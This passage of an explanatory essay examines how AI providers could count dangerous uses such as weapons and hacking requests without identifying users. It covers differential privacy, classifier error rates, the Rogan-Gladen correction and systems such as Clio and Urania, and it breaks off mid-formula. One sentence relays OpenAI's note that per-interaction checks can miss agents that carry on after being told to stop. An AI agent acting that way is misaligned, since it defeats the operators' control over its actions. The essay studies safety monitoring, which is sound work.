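# Counting dangerous AI use without naming users: what the provider must read first

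## What is aggregate AI risk telemetry, and what is it an alternative to?

Aggregate AI risk telemetry is regular statistical reporting on how often people use an AI service for dangerous purposes, without naming any user or AI agent. For example, a company might count the requests about biological weapons and the requests about breaking into computers each month, and send both totals to a government office. Telemetry is an engineering term for measurements that a running system sends back to the people responsible for it. The idea of aggregate reporting comes from a wider debate about how governments can learn what happens with AI models after their release. One alternative is agent identity, a system of persistent identifiers that let an investigator link an action to a particular AI agent.

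Most people who use a powerful AI model send it requests over the internet and never hold a copy of it. The model is a very large file of numbers that runs on specialised processors in a data centre. A model used this way is called a hosted model, and the company that runs it is the provider. Several companies may share the work. According to *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024), OpenAI develops and hosts the models behind ChatGPT and also makes the app, whereas Microsoft hosts a model that the French company Mistral developed. An AI agent is a model together with software that lets it act, for example by opening files, running code or filling in web forms. Telemetry would count interactions. An interaction is one request and its response, including any actions (tool calls) that an agent takes along the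 way.

### The path of a request

When someone types a question into a chatbot app on a phone, the app encrypts the text before sending it, using the same kind of encryption that protects online banking. If the phone is on a café's wifi, the café can see that it contacted the provider but can't read the question. The provider's servers decrypt the text, which stays in readable form, or plaintext, while the model computes a reply. The servers then encrypt the reply and send it back.

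Often another company sits between the user and the model's host. Duolingo, which makes language-learning software, built one of its products on OpenAI's GPT-4, so a learner's sentence passes through Duolingo before it reaches the host. Stein and colleagues note that in such cases both companies receive the usage data, although users and application developers often expect privacy from the host.

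When someone uses an AI agent, the provider's servers handle the files and web pages the agent opens as well as the words the user types. For example, if a user tells an agent to sort a folder of invoices, the model first replies with an instruction to open the folder. Software carries out the instruction and sends the contents back to the provider as the model's next input, and this repeats until the job is done.

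Messaging services such as Signal use end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the sender and recipient can decrypt a message, and the company cannot read it. A hosted model does not fit this scheme easily, because the company has to compute on the text. According to *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's description of its own cloud AI service, the data-centre hardware "requires unencrypted access to the user's request", which rules out end-to-end encryption. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) sets a strict test for AI features in encrypted messengers. Processing content off the user's device is compatible with end-to-end encryption only if no third party, including the model provider, handles it unencrypted. Ordinary chatbots do not try to meet that test, because the user is writing to the provider.

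### What a report would contain

Take an invented provider that handled 200 million interactions in March. Its report might look like this:

| Category | Interactions | Refusals by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 412 | 371 |
| Chemical weapons | 190 | 166 |
| Cyberattacks | 9,640 | 6,120 |
| None of these | 199,989,758 | not reported |

A regulator could learn a fair amount from four rows. Biological-weapons requests ran at about two per million, and if that rate tripled in the month after a new model came out, somebody should find out why. The refusal counts are also useful, because 41 requests in the first row got some kind of answer and the regulator could ask the provider what those answers contained. Stein and colleagues list misuse statistics, such as declined requests and account closures, among the data that governments could begin to request to measure the scale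 of misuse and how well safeguards work.

They also list two drawbacks. Attackers can learn something from the published figures about what gets caught, and a duty to report gives a company a reason to detect less. The second seems more serious to me, because a provider with an accurate classifier (the program that assigns each interaction to a category) will report more danger than a careless competitor with the same customers.

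### Who has asked for such figures

In *Safe beyond sale* (2024), Stein and Dunlop had already complained that companies were deploying AI rapidly while information about the deployment was missing. Their later proposal, with Bernardi, has governments start with voluntary requests and make them binding where necessary. It is modeled on the UK's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies. Others have made similar but milder requests. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, called for summary statistics on AI use in high-risk fields such as health care and education. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil-society groups together, considers model providers well placed to collect and aggregate this information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal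 Deployments?* (2026) extends the request to models that a developer uses only in-house, for which the figures would include no prompts from the public.

AI companies already publish some numbers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades companies on safety, records that Anthropic publishes counts of banned accounts, appeals, reports of child sexual abuse material and requests from law enforcement. These counts describe what the company did about misuse but don't give a rate for each kind of danger. Anthropic's longer misuse reports consist of case studies. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, the company warned in the September 2026 edition that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and were the most notable it had found, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

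US law does not generally require AI companies to alert the authorities when users ask about pathogens or poisons, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. Anthropic's draft federal bill, as the law firm Baker Botts summarises it in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would require developers to report major safety incidents, which is different from counting everyday use.

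California comes closer, with two laws. One requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about those incidents, according to the statute's text on the legal database CounselStack. The state does this aggregating, starting from incidents that a company has already noticed.

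The other law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), is closer to actual telemetry, although it concerns suicide rather than weapons. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots, which are built for conversation and emotional support, must report each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. The report may not include "any identifiers or personal information about users". According to California Legislature analysts, an earlier draft would have required operators to report how many times they detected suicidal thoughts in what users wrote. Under the final version, an operator still has to detect those thoughts before it can make a referral. California has therefore already passed a law requiring an anonymous count that depends on software examining what people tell a chatbot in private.

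Compulsory reporting about dangerous use also raises a constitutional question in the United States. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, notes that people may reasonably expect to use these tools without government surveillance, and that the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, typically protects such expectations. It still favours carefully designed oversight. The constitutional question is one reason statistics without names are attractive.

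### Agent identity

Agent identity traces individual actions instead of counting them in total. If an agent probed a hospital's network, a provider using telemetry might add one to its count of cyberattacks, and the hospital would learn nothing. If the agent's traffic carried an identifier, the hospital could report it, and an investigator could follow it to the developer and, under stricter rules, to the person who started the agent. The drawback is a lasting link between people and what their agents do. However, telemetry depends on classifying the text of prompts, and in principle an identifier does not. The two can be used together, and Stein and colleagues recommend that governments support both.

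### Differential privacy and the trusted curator

A statistic can identify someone even if it leaves out names. If a small company's account shows one biological-weapons request in March and the company employs one biologist, a reader can identify her from the count. Differential privacy is the standard mathematical way to limit this risk. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes it as giving a formal bound on what a data release reveals about any individual.

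The definition compares two data sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one person's data is missing from the second. A publishing procedure M is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. Any figure that comes out would have been almost as likely without that person's data. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

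The usual way to achieve this for a count is to add random noise. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposal for AI that runs on users' own devices, uses the common method of drawing the noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. The distribution's scale is the sensitivity (the most that one person can change the result) divided by ε.

Suppose 130 users asked about biological weapons in March. Adding or removing one user changes that count by at most 1, so with ε = 1 the noise added to the count has scale 1. The provider might publish 131, and about 95 times in 100 the published figure falls within 3 of the true count. A reader who already knew about 129 of the users still could not tell whether the last person was among them, because including that person makes any published figure at most about 2.7 times (e¹) as likely.

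Counting interactions instead of users requires more noise, because one user can have many interactions. If the provider counts at most ten per user, the sensitivity is 10, the noise has scale 10, and the 95 per cent range widens to about 30 either way. That matters little for a count of 412 but would obscure a count of 4, and the rarest categories may well be the ones a regulator most wants to watch. Repeated reporting also weakens the privacy guarantee. If a user appears in all twelve monthly reports, each at ε = 1, the simplest accounting adds the parameters to get ε = 12. The bound is then e¹², or about 163,000, which guarantees almost nothing. According to *Agents That Know Too Much*, this problem, called composition, is the main difficulty for agents, since one session can involve many steps.

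None of this arithmetic protects the raw data. In the classic arrangement, a trusted curator holds everyone's records, computes the totals, adds the noise and publishes only the result. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, write that for recordings people make on their phones, a company ordinarily logs the transcripts on a central server, classifies them there and then runs private counts over the categories. (They write for Google, which built a system to avoid that central log.) They add that the guarantee holds whatever question the classifier answers about each transcript, even one designed to single out a particular user, because the protection applies to the step that adds up the results. This should reassure anyone worried about the published table, but a small ε is no evidence about what happened to the text beforehand.

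For hosted models, the curator is usually the provider. To fill in the last row of the invented report, the provider's software had to examine 199,989,758 interactions that had nothing to do with weapons or hacking. Producing a count that names nobody may still require the curator to read every interaction, and the case for telemetry depends on whether that is acceptable or avoidable.

### Scanning, retention and human review

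Arguments about AI privacy often confuse different meanings of "reading". Scanning means that a program examines the text as it passes. Retention means that the provider keeps a copy afterwards. Human review means that an employee looks at it. Each can happen without most of the others, so a promise about one does not cover the rest.

Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for businesses, shows how scanning, storage and human review fit together. Microsoft says that its content filters scan prompts and responses in real time without storing them. A separate abuse monitoring system may capture a sample of a customer's prompts and responses when its algorithms flag a possible violation. However, Microsoft's accounts of how much it keeps do not quite agree. Answering De Ieso (2025) in *Azure OpenAI*, a thread on Microsoft's question site, a moderator from the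 company's external staff wrote that Microsoft stores prompts and responses for 30 days for abuse monitoring, without mentioning flagging as a condition. Microsoft limits human review to authorised employees, who need a manager's approval for access and confirm or correct the program's classification. Customers whom Microsoft has approved for "modified abuse monitoring" are exempt from that review.

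The contract term "zero data retention" causes particular confusion because it covers only what the provider keeps after answering. A provider can honour it while scanning every prompt. Illinois ARDC, which disciplines lawyers in that state, warns that providers are likely to hold abuse-monitoring logs for a period, often 30 days, even when a customer has set the model's own retention to zero, and that people or programs may review those logs.

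Privacy tools for analysts can also combine aggregate reporting with investigation of individual accounts. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) automatically sorts conversations into topic clusters and shows analysts only the clusters, but safety staff with the right permissions can trace a suspicious cluster to individual accounts.

The simplest telemetry needs only scanning. A program could classify an interaction, add one to a count and discard the text within seconds. Retention and human review are needed when someone wants to check the counts. If the provider has kept none of the 412 conversations counted as being about biological weapons, no one can check that they were.

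## Why must each interaction be classified before anything can be counted?

Suppose a provider handles n interactions in a month, x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. Let f be the rule that labels them, so that f(x) = 1 if x belongs in a category, say biological weapons, and f(x) = 0 if it does not. The month's count is

C = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ) = Σ f(xᵢ).

The count C has one term for every interaction, and a program or person has to work out each term before adding them up. If five interactions give C = 1, the total doesn't show which one was dangerous, but all five still had to be classified to get it. Designs that add noise on each user's own device still have to compute f, but they do so on the device.

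Instead of classifying every interaction, the provider could classify a random 1% and multiply the count of dangerous ones by 100, much as pollsters question a thousand people and scale up. This works for common uses but is unreliable for rare ones. If 100 interactions out of 10 million are dangerous, a 1% sample contains one of them on average and none about 37% of the time. The estimate would therefore vary by chance between 0, 100, 200 and higher from month to month.

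The other option is to replace xᵢ with something less revealing that still gives the correct value of f. Anyone who holds this substitute can learn the label from it, so at best it reveals the label and little else.

### Counting without the text

Companies already fight a lot of abuse without reading messages. Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, surveyed 13 people who answered for services such as WhatsApp, Instagram messaging and Wikidata. She calls a technique content-oblivious if it doesn't depend on the provider being able to open users' messages at will. Every provider in the survey used the two techniques she studied most closely, metadata analysis and user reports. The strongest case for them is *Outside Looking In* (2021), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found that both can detect significant amounts of abuse on end-to-end encrypted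 services but asked for more research on how well they work. That evidence comes from messaging and social media, where abuse tends to leave a pattern in the metadata or a victim who can report it, while abuse of an AI service often leaves neither.

Account metadata covers when someone opened an account, how they pay, where they connect from and how often they send requests. A provider could use it to count accounts opened on the same day with the same card, or accounts that send requests around the clock. These counts help against spam, where the volume itself is the offence. But a question about growing a pathogen, sent by a paying customer on a weekday afternoon, has the same metadata as a question about baking bread. The size and timing of encrypted packets can sometimes reveal a chat's topic, but a provider that used them this way would still be recovering content.

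Token volume is an even worse indicator of danger. (Tokens are the short chunks of text, often less than a word, in which providers measure and bill usage.) Aubakirova, Atallah and Clark (2026) studied more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Usage logs were enough to show volumes by model, region and month, but to find out what people used the models for, they ran a Google text classifier on an opt-in sample of 0.25% of the prompts. A sample that small would be enough to measure a common use such as programming, but if 100 of 10 million interactions were dangerous, it would miss all 100 almost four times in five.

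Tool-call names seem more useful, at least for agents, but they can't always distinguish dangerous use from harmless use. A provider could log that an agent called "open_file", "run_command" and "send_email", and discard everything else. It could then count how many agents ran code or sent email, and if a laboratory supplier offered a tool for ordering DNA, it could count the orders. But an agent can use "run_command" to list the files in a folder or to break into a server, and the provider must read the text of the command to tell which. Tool names also miss someone who only wants advice about a poison, because that conversation involves no tool calls.

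Providers in Pfefferkorn's survey rated user complaints the most useful way to detect most kinds of abuse. The clear exception was child sexual abuse imagery, for which they strongly preferred automatic scanning, probably because people who trade such images don't report each other. Chatbot misuse presents the same problem, since someone asking for help with a poison has no reason to report himself. A provider could use complaints to count people whom an agent has harassed or defrauded. Each complaint would also show the provider the text involved, although in this case somebody chose to share it.

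That leaves harms seen from outside, such as poisonings, break-ins and fraud losses, which a government can count without access to any AI company. This count would miss every failed attempt and every request that a model refused, and investigators will often not know which AI service a culprit used, if any. The figures also come only after the harm has built up, a criticism that Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) make of outcome research in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study of chatbots' psychological risks. The method works worst for biological weapons, because in a year with no attacks, either four people or four thousand could have asked for help.

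### What classification adds to answering

Running a classifier on the provider's own servers may not expose the user's text any further, because the hosted model already has to process the text and the classifier doesn't reveal it to another company.

Counting the model's refusals would not be enough, even though refusing a request could be seen as a way of classifying it. In the invented March report, this count would have missed the 41 biological-weapons requests that the model did not refuse, which are the ones a regulator would most want to know about. A program would also have to examine each reply to recognise a refusal. Akpinar and colleagues run their detectors on the model's replies alone, partly to limit the use of users' own words. This reduces that use, though a reply usually makes the question fairly plain.

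Classifying an interaction can also leave a judgment about the user on record, which answering a question does not. If an epidemiologist asks how anthrax spreads, there may then be a record that her account had an interaction in the category "biological weapons" on 14 March, and that judgment may be false. The provider can avoid creating this record by discarding each label as soon as it is counted, but then it cannot limit how much one person contributes to the total.

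Somebody also has to choose the categories. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined their own small company's ordering assistant for a Singapore coffee brand. A language model graded test conversations only on intent, brand voice and personalisation, but it often described other faults in free-text notes. Of 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts, 113 were scored under "brand voice" because the grading scheme had no better category. This is one company's product, but a count of dangerous use would have the same weakness if its categories were badly chosen.

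The choice of classifier matters as much. Akpinar and colleagues ran four detectors over the same 10,066 chatbot replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, looking for eight behaviours such as claiming to be conscious. The detectors flagged between 0.4% and 3.8% of the replies. Because an official statistic could differ almost tenfold with the choice of software, the definition of f needs to be published. Changes to f also need some control, because a provider that already scans everything for weapons can start scanning for something else by editing a list, without any new access to the text.

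The last issue is how the provider uses what it reads. Someone who hires a translator for a letter expects her to read it, but he might still object if she kept a tally for the authorities of letters that mention smuggling, even one without names. The tally would be a much smaller intrusion than a list of clients, but he didn't hire her to keep it, and having to read the letter to translate it doesn't by itself justify counting it.

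### Ten million interactions, 100 of them dangerous

Suppose the provider accepts all this and runs a good classifier. It catches 90% of dangerous interactions (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.9% of harmless ones (its specificity), so it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless interactions. In a month with 10 million interactions, 100 of them dangerous, the rounded results are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
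|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 10,090 | 9,989,910 | 10,000,000 |

The provider reports 10,090 dangerous interactions, about a hundred times too many. The chance that a given flag is correct is called the positive predictive value. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula, which is true flags divided by all flags. Only 90 of the 10,090 flags are correct, so the value is 0.9%. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless interaction in 111,000.

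The trend in total flags is no more reliable than the total itself as a measure of dangerous use. If dangerous use doubled to 200, total flags would rise from 10,090 to about 10,180, less than 1%. If an update to the classifier raised its false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.11%, flags would rise by 1,000. A regulator tracking the published totals would miss the doubling in dangerous use and react to the classifier update.

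OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that at such low rates, small differences in method can change the figures significantly. It compared the task to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Anthropic's Clio paper reported that the company's safety classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their résumés, programmers working on network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics.

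### Correcting the count

Epidemiologists have had a correction for this since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published the estimator that carries their names. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in two lines. Let ρ be the true share of dangerous interactions, p the share that the classifier flags, α the sensitivity and β the specificity. Flags come from dangerous interactions that the classifier catches and harmless ones that it gets wrong, so

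p = αρ + (1 − β)(1 − ρ).

Solving for ρ gives

ρ = (p + β − 1) / (α + β − 1).

In the example, p is 0.001009, so the numerator is 0.001009 − 0.001 = 0.000009 and the denominator is 0.9 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.899. Dividing them gives about 0.00001, or 100 interactions in 10 million, which is the correct count.

The corrected count was right because the error rates were known exactly, and even small errors in those rates change the result a lot. If the provider assumed a false-positive rate of 0.09% when it was really 0.1%, the same 10,090 flags would give a corrected count of about 1,210. If it assumed 0.11%, the corrected count would be about minus 1,010. Edwards and colleagues note that impossible answers like this show that the assumed error rates do not fit the data. But 1,210 is a possible count, so the provider could not tell from it that the assumed rate was wrong.

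Even if the classifier's error rates were known exactly, the corrected count would be very noisy, because the number of false flags varies by chance. For a true count of 100, the variance formula from Edwards and colleagues gives a 95% margin of about 220 either way. This margin excludes any uncertainty about the classifier itself.

To estimate α and β, someone has to run the classifier on examples whose true labels are known and count its mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains how to do this when the classifier is a language model and people supply the true labels. It also shows that the uncorrected figure is too high whenever the true share is below a threshold set by the classifier's error rates. For a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, that threshold is 75%. The error rates in the worked example give a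 threshold of about 1%, so the raw count will be too high for anything as rare as weapons requests. In one of the paper's settings, about 200 labelled examples were enough to estimate the true share to within a band ten percentage points wide. That is precise enough to judge whether a chatbot answers 60% or 70% of questions correctly, but far too imprecise for something that happens once in 100,000 interactions.

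A medical example in the paper by Edwards and colleagues shows the same problem. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Much of that uncertainty arises because the study that measured the test's errors included only 32 women without HIV. In the AI example, a team could label 100,000 harmless interactions by hand and still have a margin of error of about 2,200 either way on a true count of 100.

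Reading 1,000 of the 10,090 flagged interactions takes a hundredth of the labour and gives a much better answer. Human reviewers would find about nine dangerous interactions and could conclude that there are between 40 and 170 among all the flagged interactions. But they would also read about 991 harmless conversations, disproportionately those of microbiologists, security engineers and crime novelists.

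A second classifier can remove many of the false flags. Akpinar and colleagues used a program that needs little compute to pick out candidates and a language model to confirm them, which cut the language model's work on WildChat by about 97%. If a confirming step removed 99% of the false flags in the example and kept every true one, 190 flags would remain, 90 of them correct, so about half of the conversations reviewers read would belong to the right people. The provider would still need evidence that the confirming step works on its own traffic.

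A reviewer who reads only flagged interactions also learns nothing about the ones the classifier missed. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks, which covered only flagged items, cannot establish recall (also called sensitivity) or how common the behaviour is. In the example, the ten missed interactions lie among 9,989,910 others, so a reviewer drawing at random would find about one per million read. The correction cannot help if the classifier misses everything, because a test that flags nothing whether or not danger is present makes the formula divide by zero. A provider that reports zero biological-weapons requests therefore cannot tell from that number whether it has blameless customers or a useless classifier. For example, in one batch of 100 of Zhang and colleagues' test conversations, the automatic quality gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed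 23 separate defects. Zhang and colleagues trace the discrepancy mostly to a wiring fault that kept the gate from using the language model's scores.

### Can invented conversations replace real ones?

A provider could avoid reading users' conversations by testing its classifier on synthetic ones, written by a language model and with the correct labels known in advance. Anthropic tested Clio this way on 19,476 synthetic chats with a known mix of topics, and Clio sorted 94% into the correct category. Akpinar and colleagues trained detectors on 47,062 chatbot replies to scripted users, then had one human annotator check a selection of the labels, who agreed with 92.4% of them. They recommend validating classifiers on synthetic and public data, because routine review of flagged traffic exposes users' conversations to reviewers.

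The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the two error rates separately, so a test set can be half dangerous even if real traffic is almost entirely harmless. But the error rates themselves must carry over from the test set to real use, and the evidence that they do is weaker for synthetic data. On conversations that people had posted from Replika, a companion chatbot, human checks found that 76% of the two-stage system's flags were correct, against 86% on the original test data. For the simple classifier alone, 38% of flags were correct, half its score on the original test data. The Replika chats often included role-play, which was absent from the training data.

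Synthetic data may be tolerable for measuring sensitivity. Real attackers will disguise their requests better than invented ones do, so the measured sensitivity will probably be too high, but the resulting error in the count is bounded. If the true sensitivity were 50% and the provider assumed 90%, it would report about 56 dangerous interactions where there were 100.

The false-positive rate is harder to measure, because a slight error in it makes the count badly wrong, and false positives come from text that a test designer would probably not think to include among harmless examples, such as the statistics of monsters in a game. Public collections of real conversations help, but people who know that others may read their chats are unlikely to behave like everyone else. So for rare categories, a provider probably needs people to read some real flagged text. It could ask those users for permission,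 or accept an estimate that is accurate only to the nearest order of magnitude.

Human labels are not fully reliable either. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate model replies in mental-health conversations, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Judging whether a question about toxins is dangerous is probably no easier.

### Danger spread over many sessions

The formula so far assumes that each interaction is dangerous or harmless on its own. But a user might ask on Monday which software a hospital's website runs, on Wednesday what flaws that version has, and on Friday for a script that tests one of them. Each request is routine for a security administrator. A classifier that examines them separately scores each one 0, so the total is 0.

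The rule that could catch this is a function of the whole series, g(x₁, x₂, x₃), and can't be broken down into a sum of separate labels. Every label here is zero, so the labels alone can't reveal the pattern. The provider has to keep some of the content, such as the text or a summary, which limits how far it can protect privacy by deleting data. A provider that deletes everything after 30 days cannot connect a question in March with one in May.

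OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a conversation may appear benign when read without the warning signs in an earlier one. ChatGPT therefore now keeps "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations, for a limited time and uses them only in serious cases involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. The notes are meant to guide the model's replies, but a counting system would need something like them to catch danger that develops over several conversations.

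The problem is most acute for business customers with zero data retention, because the provider has promised to keep none of their data. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the existing safety checks for these customers judge each interaction separately. The announcement lists what such checks can miss, including people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research, and agents that carry on after being told to stop. OpenAI plans to compare related interactions automatically, which still requires stored content, but that content will stay in storage the customer controls or under encryption keys the customer holds.

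Even simple statistics can require the provider to keep some records between interactions. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Counting messages takes only a running total, but counting users requires linking a week's flags to accounts, so that someone who writes ten such messages counts once. The cap of ten interactions per user in the earlier differential-privacy example also requires a tally for each user.

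Detecting coordination across accounts requires the most analysis. Clio found a large group of accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and the abuse became visible only when software compared conversations from many customers. Anthropic says that Clio will miss an isolated example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations, and that it cannot establish what a user intends. For ordinary research, Clio discards clusters that come from only a few accounts and removes any that contain private information. Anthropic switches both protections off for safety work, because a rule that hides small groups of ordinary users would also hide small groups of attackers.

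## What do AI companies read and keep to produce these figures?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a method for turning private conversations into statistics. In all three, a language model reads every sampled conversation or message, and researchers see only labels or summaries. For safety monitoring, however, a company may keep the text longer and let some employees read it to catch attackers.

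### Clio, step by step

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. For its published report on how people use Claude, Anthropic sampled one million conversations from eight days in October 2024. All came from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, its chatbot site, so the report leaves out business customers, including those whose software calls the model directly.

Clio then records several attributes of each conversation, which Anthropic calls facets. Ordinary code computes the simple ones, such as the number of turns. For others, such as the task the user wanted done, a small language model called Claude 3 Haiku reads the transcript and answers in at most two sentences. Anthropic instructs the model to leave out names, locations, phone numbers and all proper nouns, but to be specific about harmful topics. One sample answer in the instructions describes a user who asked how to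 make anthrax and was refused.

The next step groups similar conversations. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers that reflects the summary's meaning, and a standard algorithm called k-means sorts these lists into k clusters. Neither program needs the transcript. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because an attacker could use them to estimate how much coordinated traffic would go unnoticed.

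A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then names and describes each cluster. It receives 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 of the nearest ones outside it, so that the name distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. (Anthropic's overview mentions "sample conversations" at this point, but the prompt in its appendix contains only summaries.)

Clio applies two privacy checks. It first drops any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations, though Anthropic doesn't publish the minimums. Another model then reads the descriptions of the remaining clusters and deletes those that contain private information. It scores each description from 1, where the text could single out an individual, to 5, where it identifies nobody. A score of 3, which means the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, is enough to pass. Finally, Claude groups the clusters into broader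 categories for analysts to browse.

So a program reads raw text only at the facet step, where it reads every conversation in the sample. Anthropic estimated that a run over 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at its 2024 prices, including $45 for extracting facets. At that rate, processing 200 million conversations, the number of interactions in the invented March report, would cost about $98,000, which a large provider could easily afford.

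The raw conversations remain in a restricted computing environment. A few authorised employees can open the individual records behind a cluster, while other staff see only the descriptions.

### How Anthropic tested Clio

Reviewers at Anthropic had to read real conversations to check Clio's summaries. They compared 200 transcripts with their summaries, half chosen at random and half because the company's safety software had flagged the last turn as potentially harmful. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests. In those cases the model usually concentrated on the more harmful requests, which is the better error if the aim is to find dangerous use.

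Reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong in their cluster. Anthropic then tested the whole system on synthetic conversations. The 94% accuracy mentioned earlier was for ordinary topics, and it fell to 84% on 19,488 conversations about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such topics, which probably also made the test conversations worse.

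Neither of those percentages gives the error rates needed for a count of dangerous use. The 84% is how often Clio put a harmful conversation into the correct one of 18 harmful categories, and the test included no harmless conversations that Clio could have mistaken for harmful ones. Anthropic also asked Claude to rate the 200 real conversations for concern from 1 to 5, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with those of human reviewers. Claude and the reviewers therefore ranked the conversations similarly, but the correlation doesn't give the sensitivity or false-positive rate required for the Rogan–Gladen correction.

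To check privacy, Anthropic ran an automated auditor on a sample of 5,000 conversations and the summaries and cluster descriptions produced from them. The auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the individual summaries. It gave almost all the cluster descriptions a privacy score of 5 and none a score of 3 or lower. These results depend on the auditor's accuracy, which Anthropic measured at 98% on 1,237 test descriptions. However, Anthropic made the test's examples of leaks by inserting fictional details into clean descriptions, so the auditor could miss kinds of leaks that nobody thought to insert, and the test would not reveal this. *Clio* offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is a paper about extracting private information from this kind of output.

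### The safety version

Anthropic uses Clio for both research and enforcement, with different privacy promises for each. It says in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, a help page for customers, that the research version gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses a specific person's behaviour. For safety work, Anthropic uses the version described earlier, which can be linked to accounts and drops the minimum sizes and the privacy audit.

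The published research left out business customers, but Anthropic runs safety analyses on some of the traffic from companies that connect their own software to Claude. In 2024 it exempted trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements from these analyses.

Anthropic gives the 2024 US elections as an example of a safety run. Claude 3 Haiku read each conversation in a sample and answered yes or no to whether it related to US politics, voting or democratic participation, "even if only loosely". Clio clustered the conversations that got a yes, and safety staff reviewed the clusters. Many were harmless, such as requests to explain the political system. Some led to further runs, limited reading by people and the removal of accounts, mostly for producing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules forbid. The yes-or-no question was bound to pick up a lot of ordinary political conversation,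 because almost no one who discusses an election with a chatbot is breaking a rule. The previous section described the same problem with rare events, but here the people affected had been talking about politics, and a flag could lead an employee to read what they wrote.

Anthropic has also used Clio to look for mistakes in its other safety software. It had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the concern level of 500,000 random conversations, and found a correlation of 0.71 between the average rating in each cluster and the share that the usual classifiers flagged. The classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. A company with such ratings already has most of what it needs for a crude national statistic, but Anthropic did not publish how many conversations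 Claude rated 4 or 5.

### Urania

Anthropic considered it difficult to apply a formal guarantee such as differential privacy to free-text descriptions. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that does so.

Urania also begins with a language model reading each conversation. The model writes a structured note that lists the topics, the user's intent, important names and organisations, and a one-sentence summary. Its instructions do not tell it to omit names, so this intermediate record can be as sensitive as the conversation. The protection comes in later steps:

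1. An embedding model turns each summary into numbers, and a differentially private version of k-means finds the cluster centres. The system assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never releases the assignments.
2. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those whose noisy size is below a threshold.
3. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords and adds noise to the counts.
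4. A language model writes the cluster's title and description from the most common keywords alone.

The model that writes the published text never sees a conversation or a summary. A user's name can't reach the output unless it is on the keyword list, and Google can build that list with differential privacy too. The noise is effective because each conversation is limited to five keywords. One conversation can therefore change at most five of the counts, each by 1, so the noise on each count has a scale of about 5/ε.

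The privacy parameters add up. Liu and colleagues prove that the output is differentially private with a total of

ε = ε(clustering) + ε(keywords) + ε(cluster sizes),

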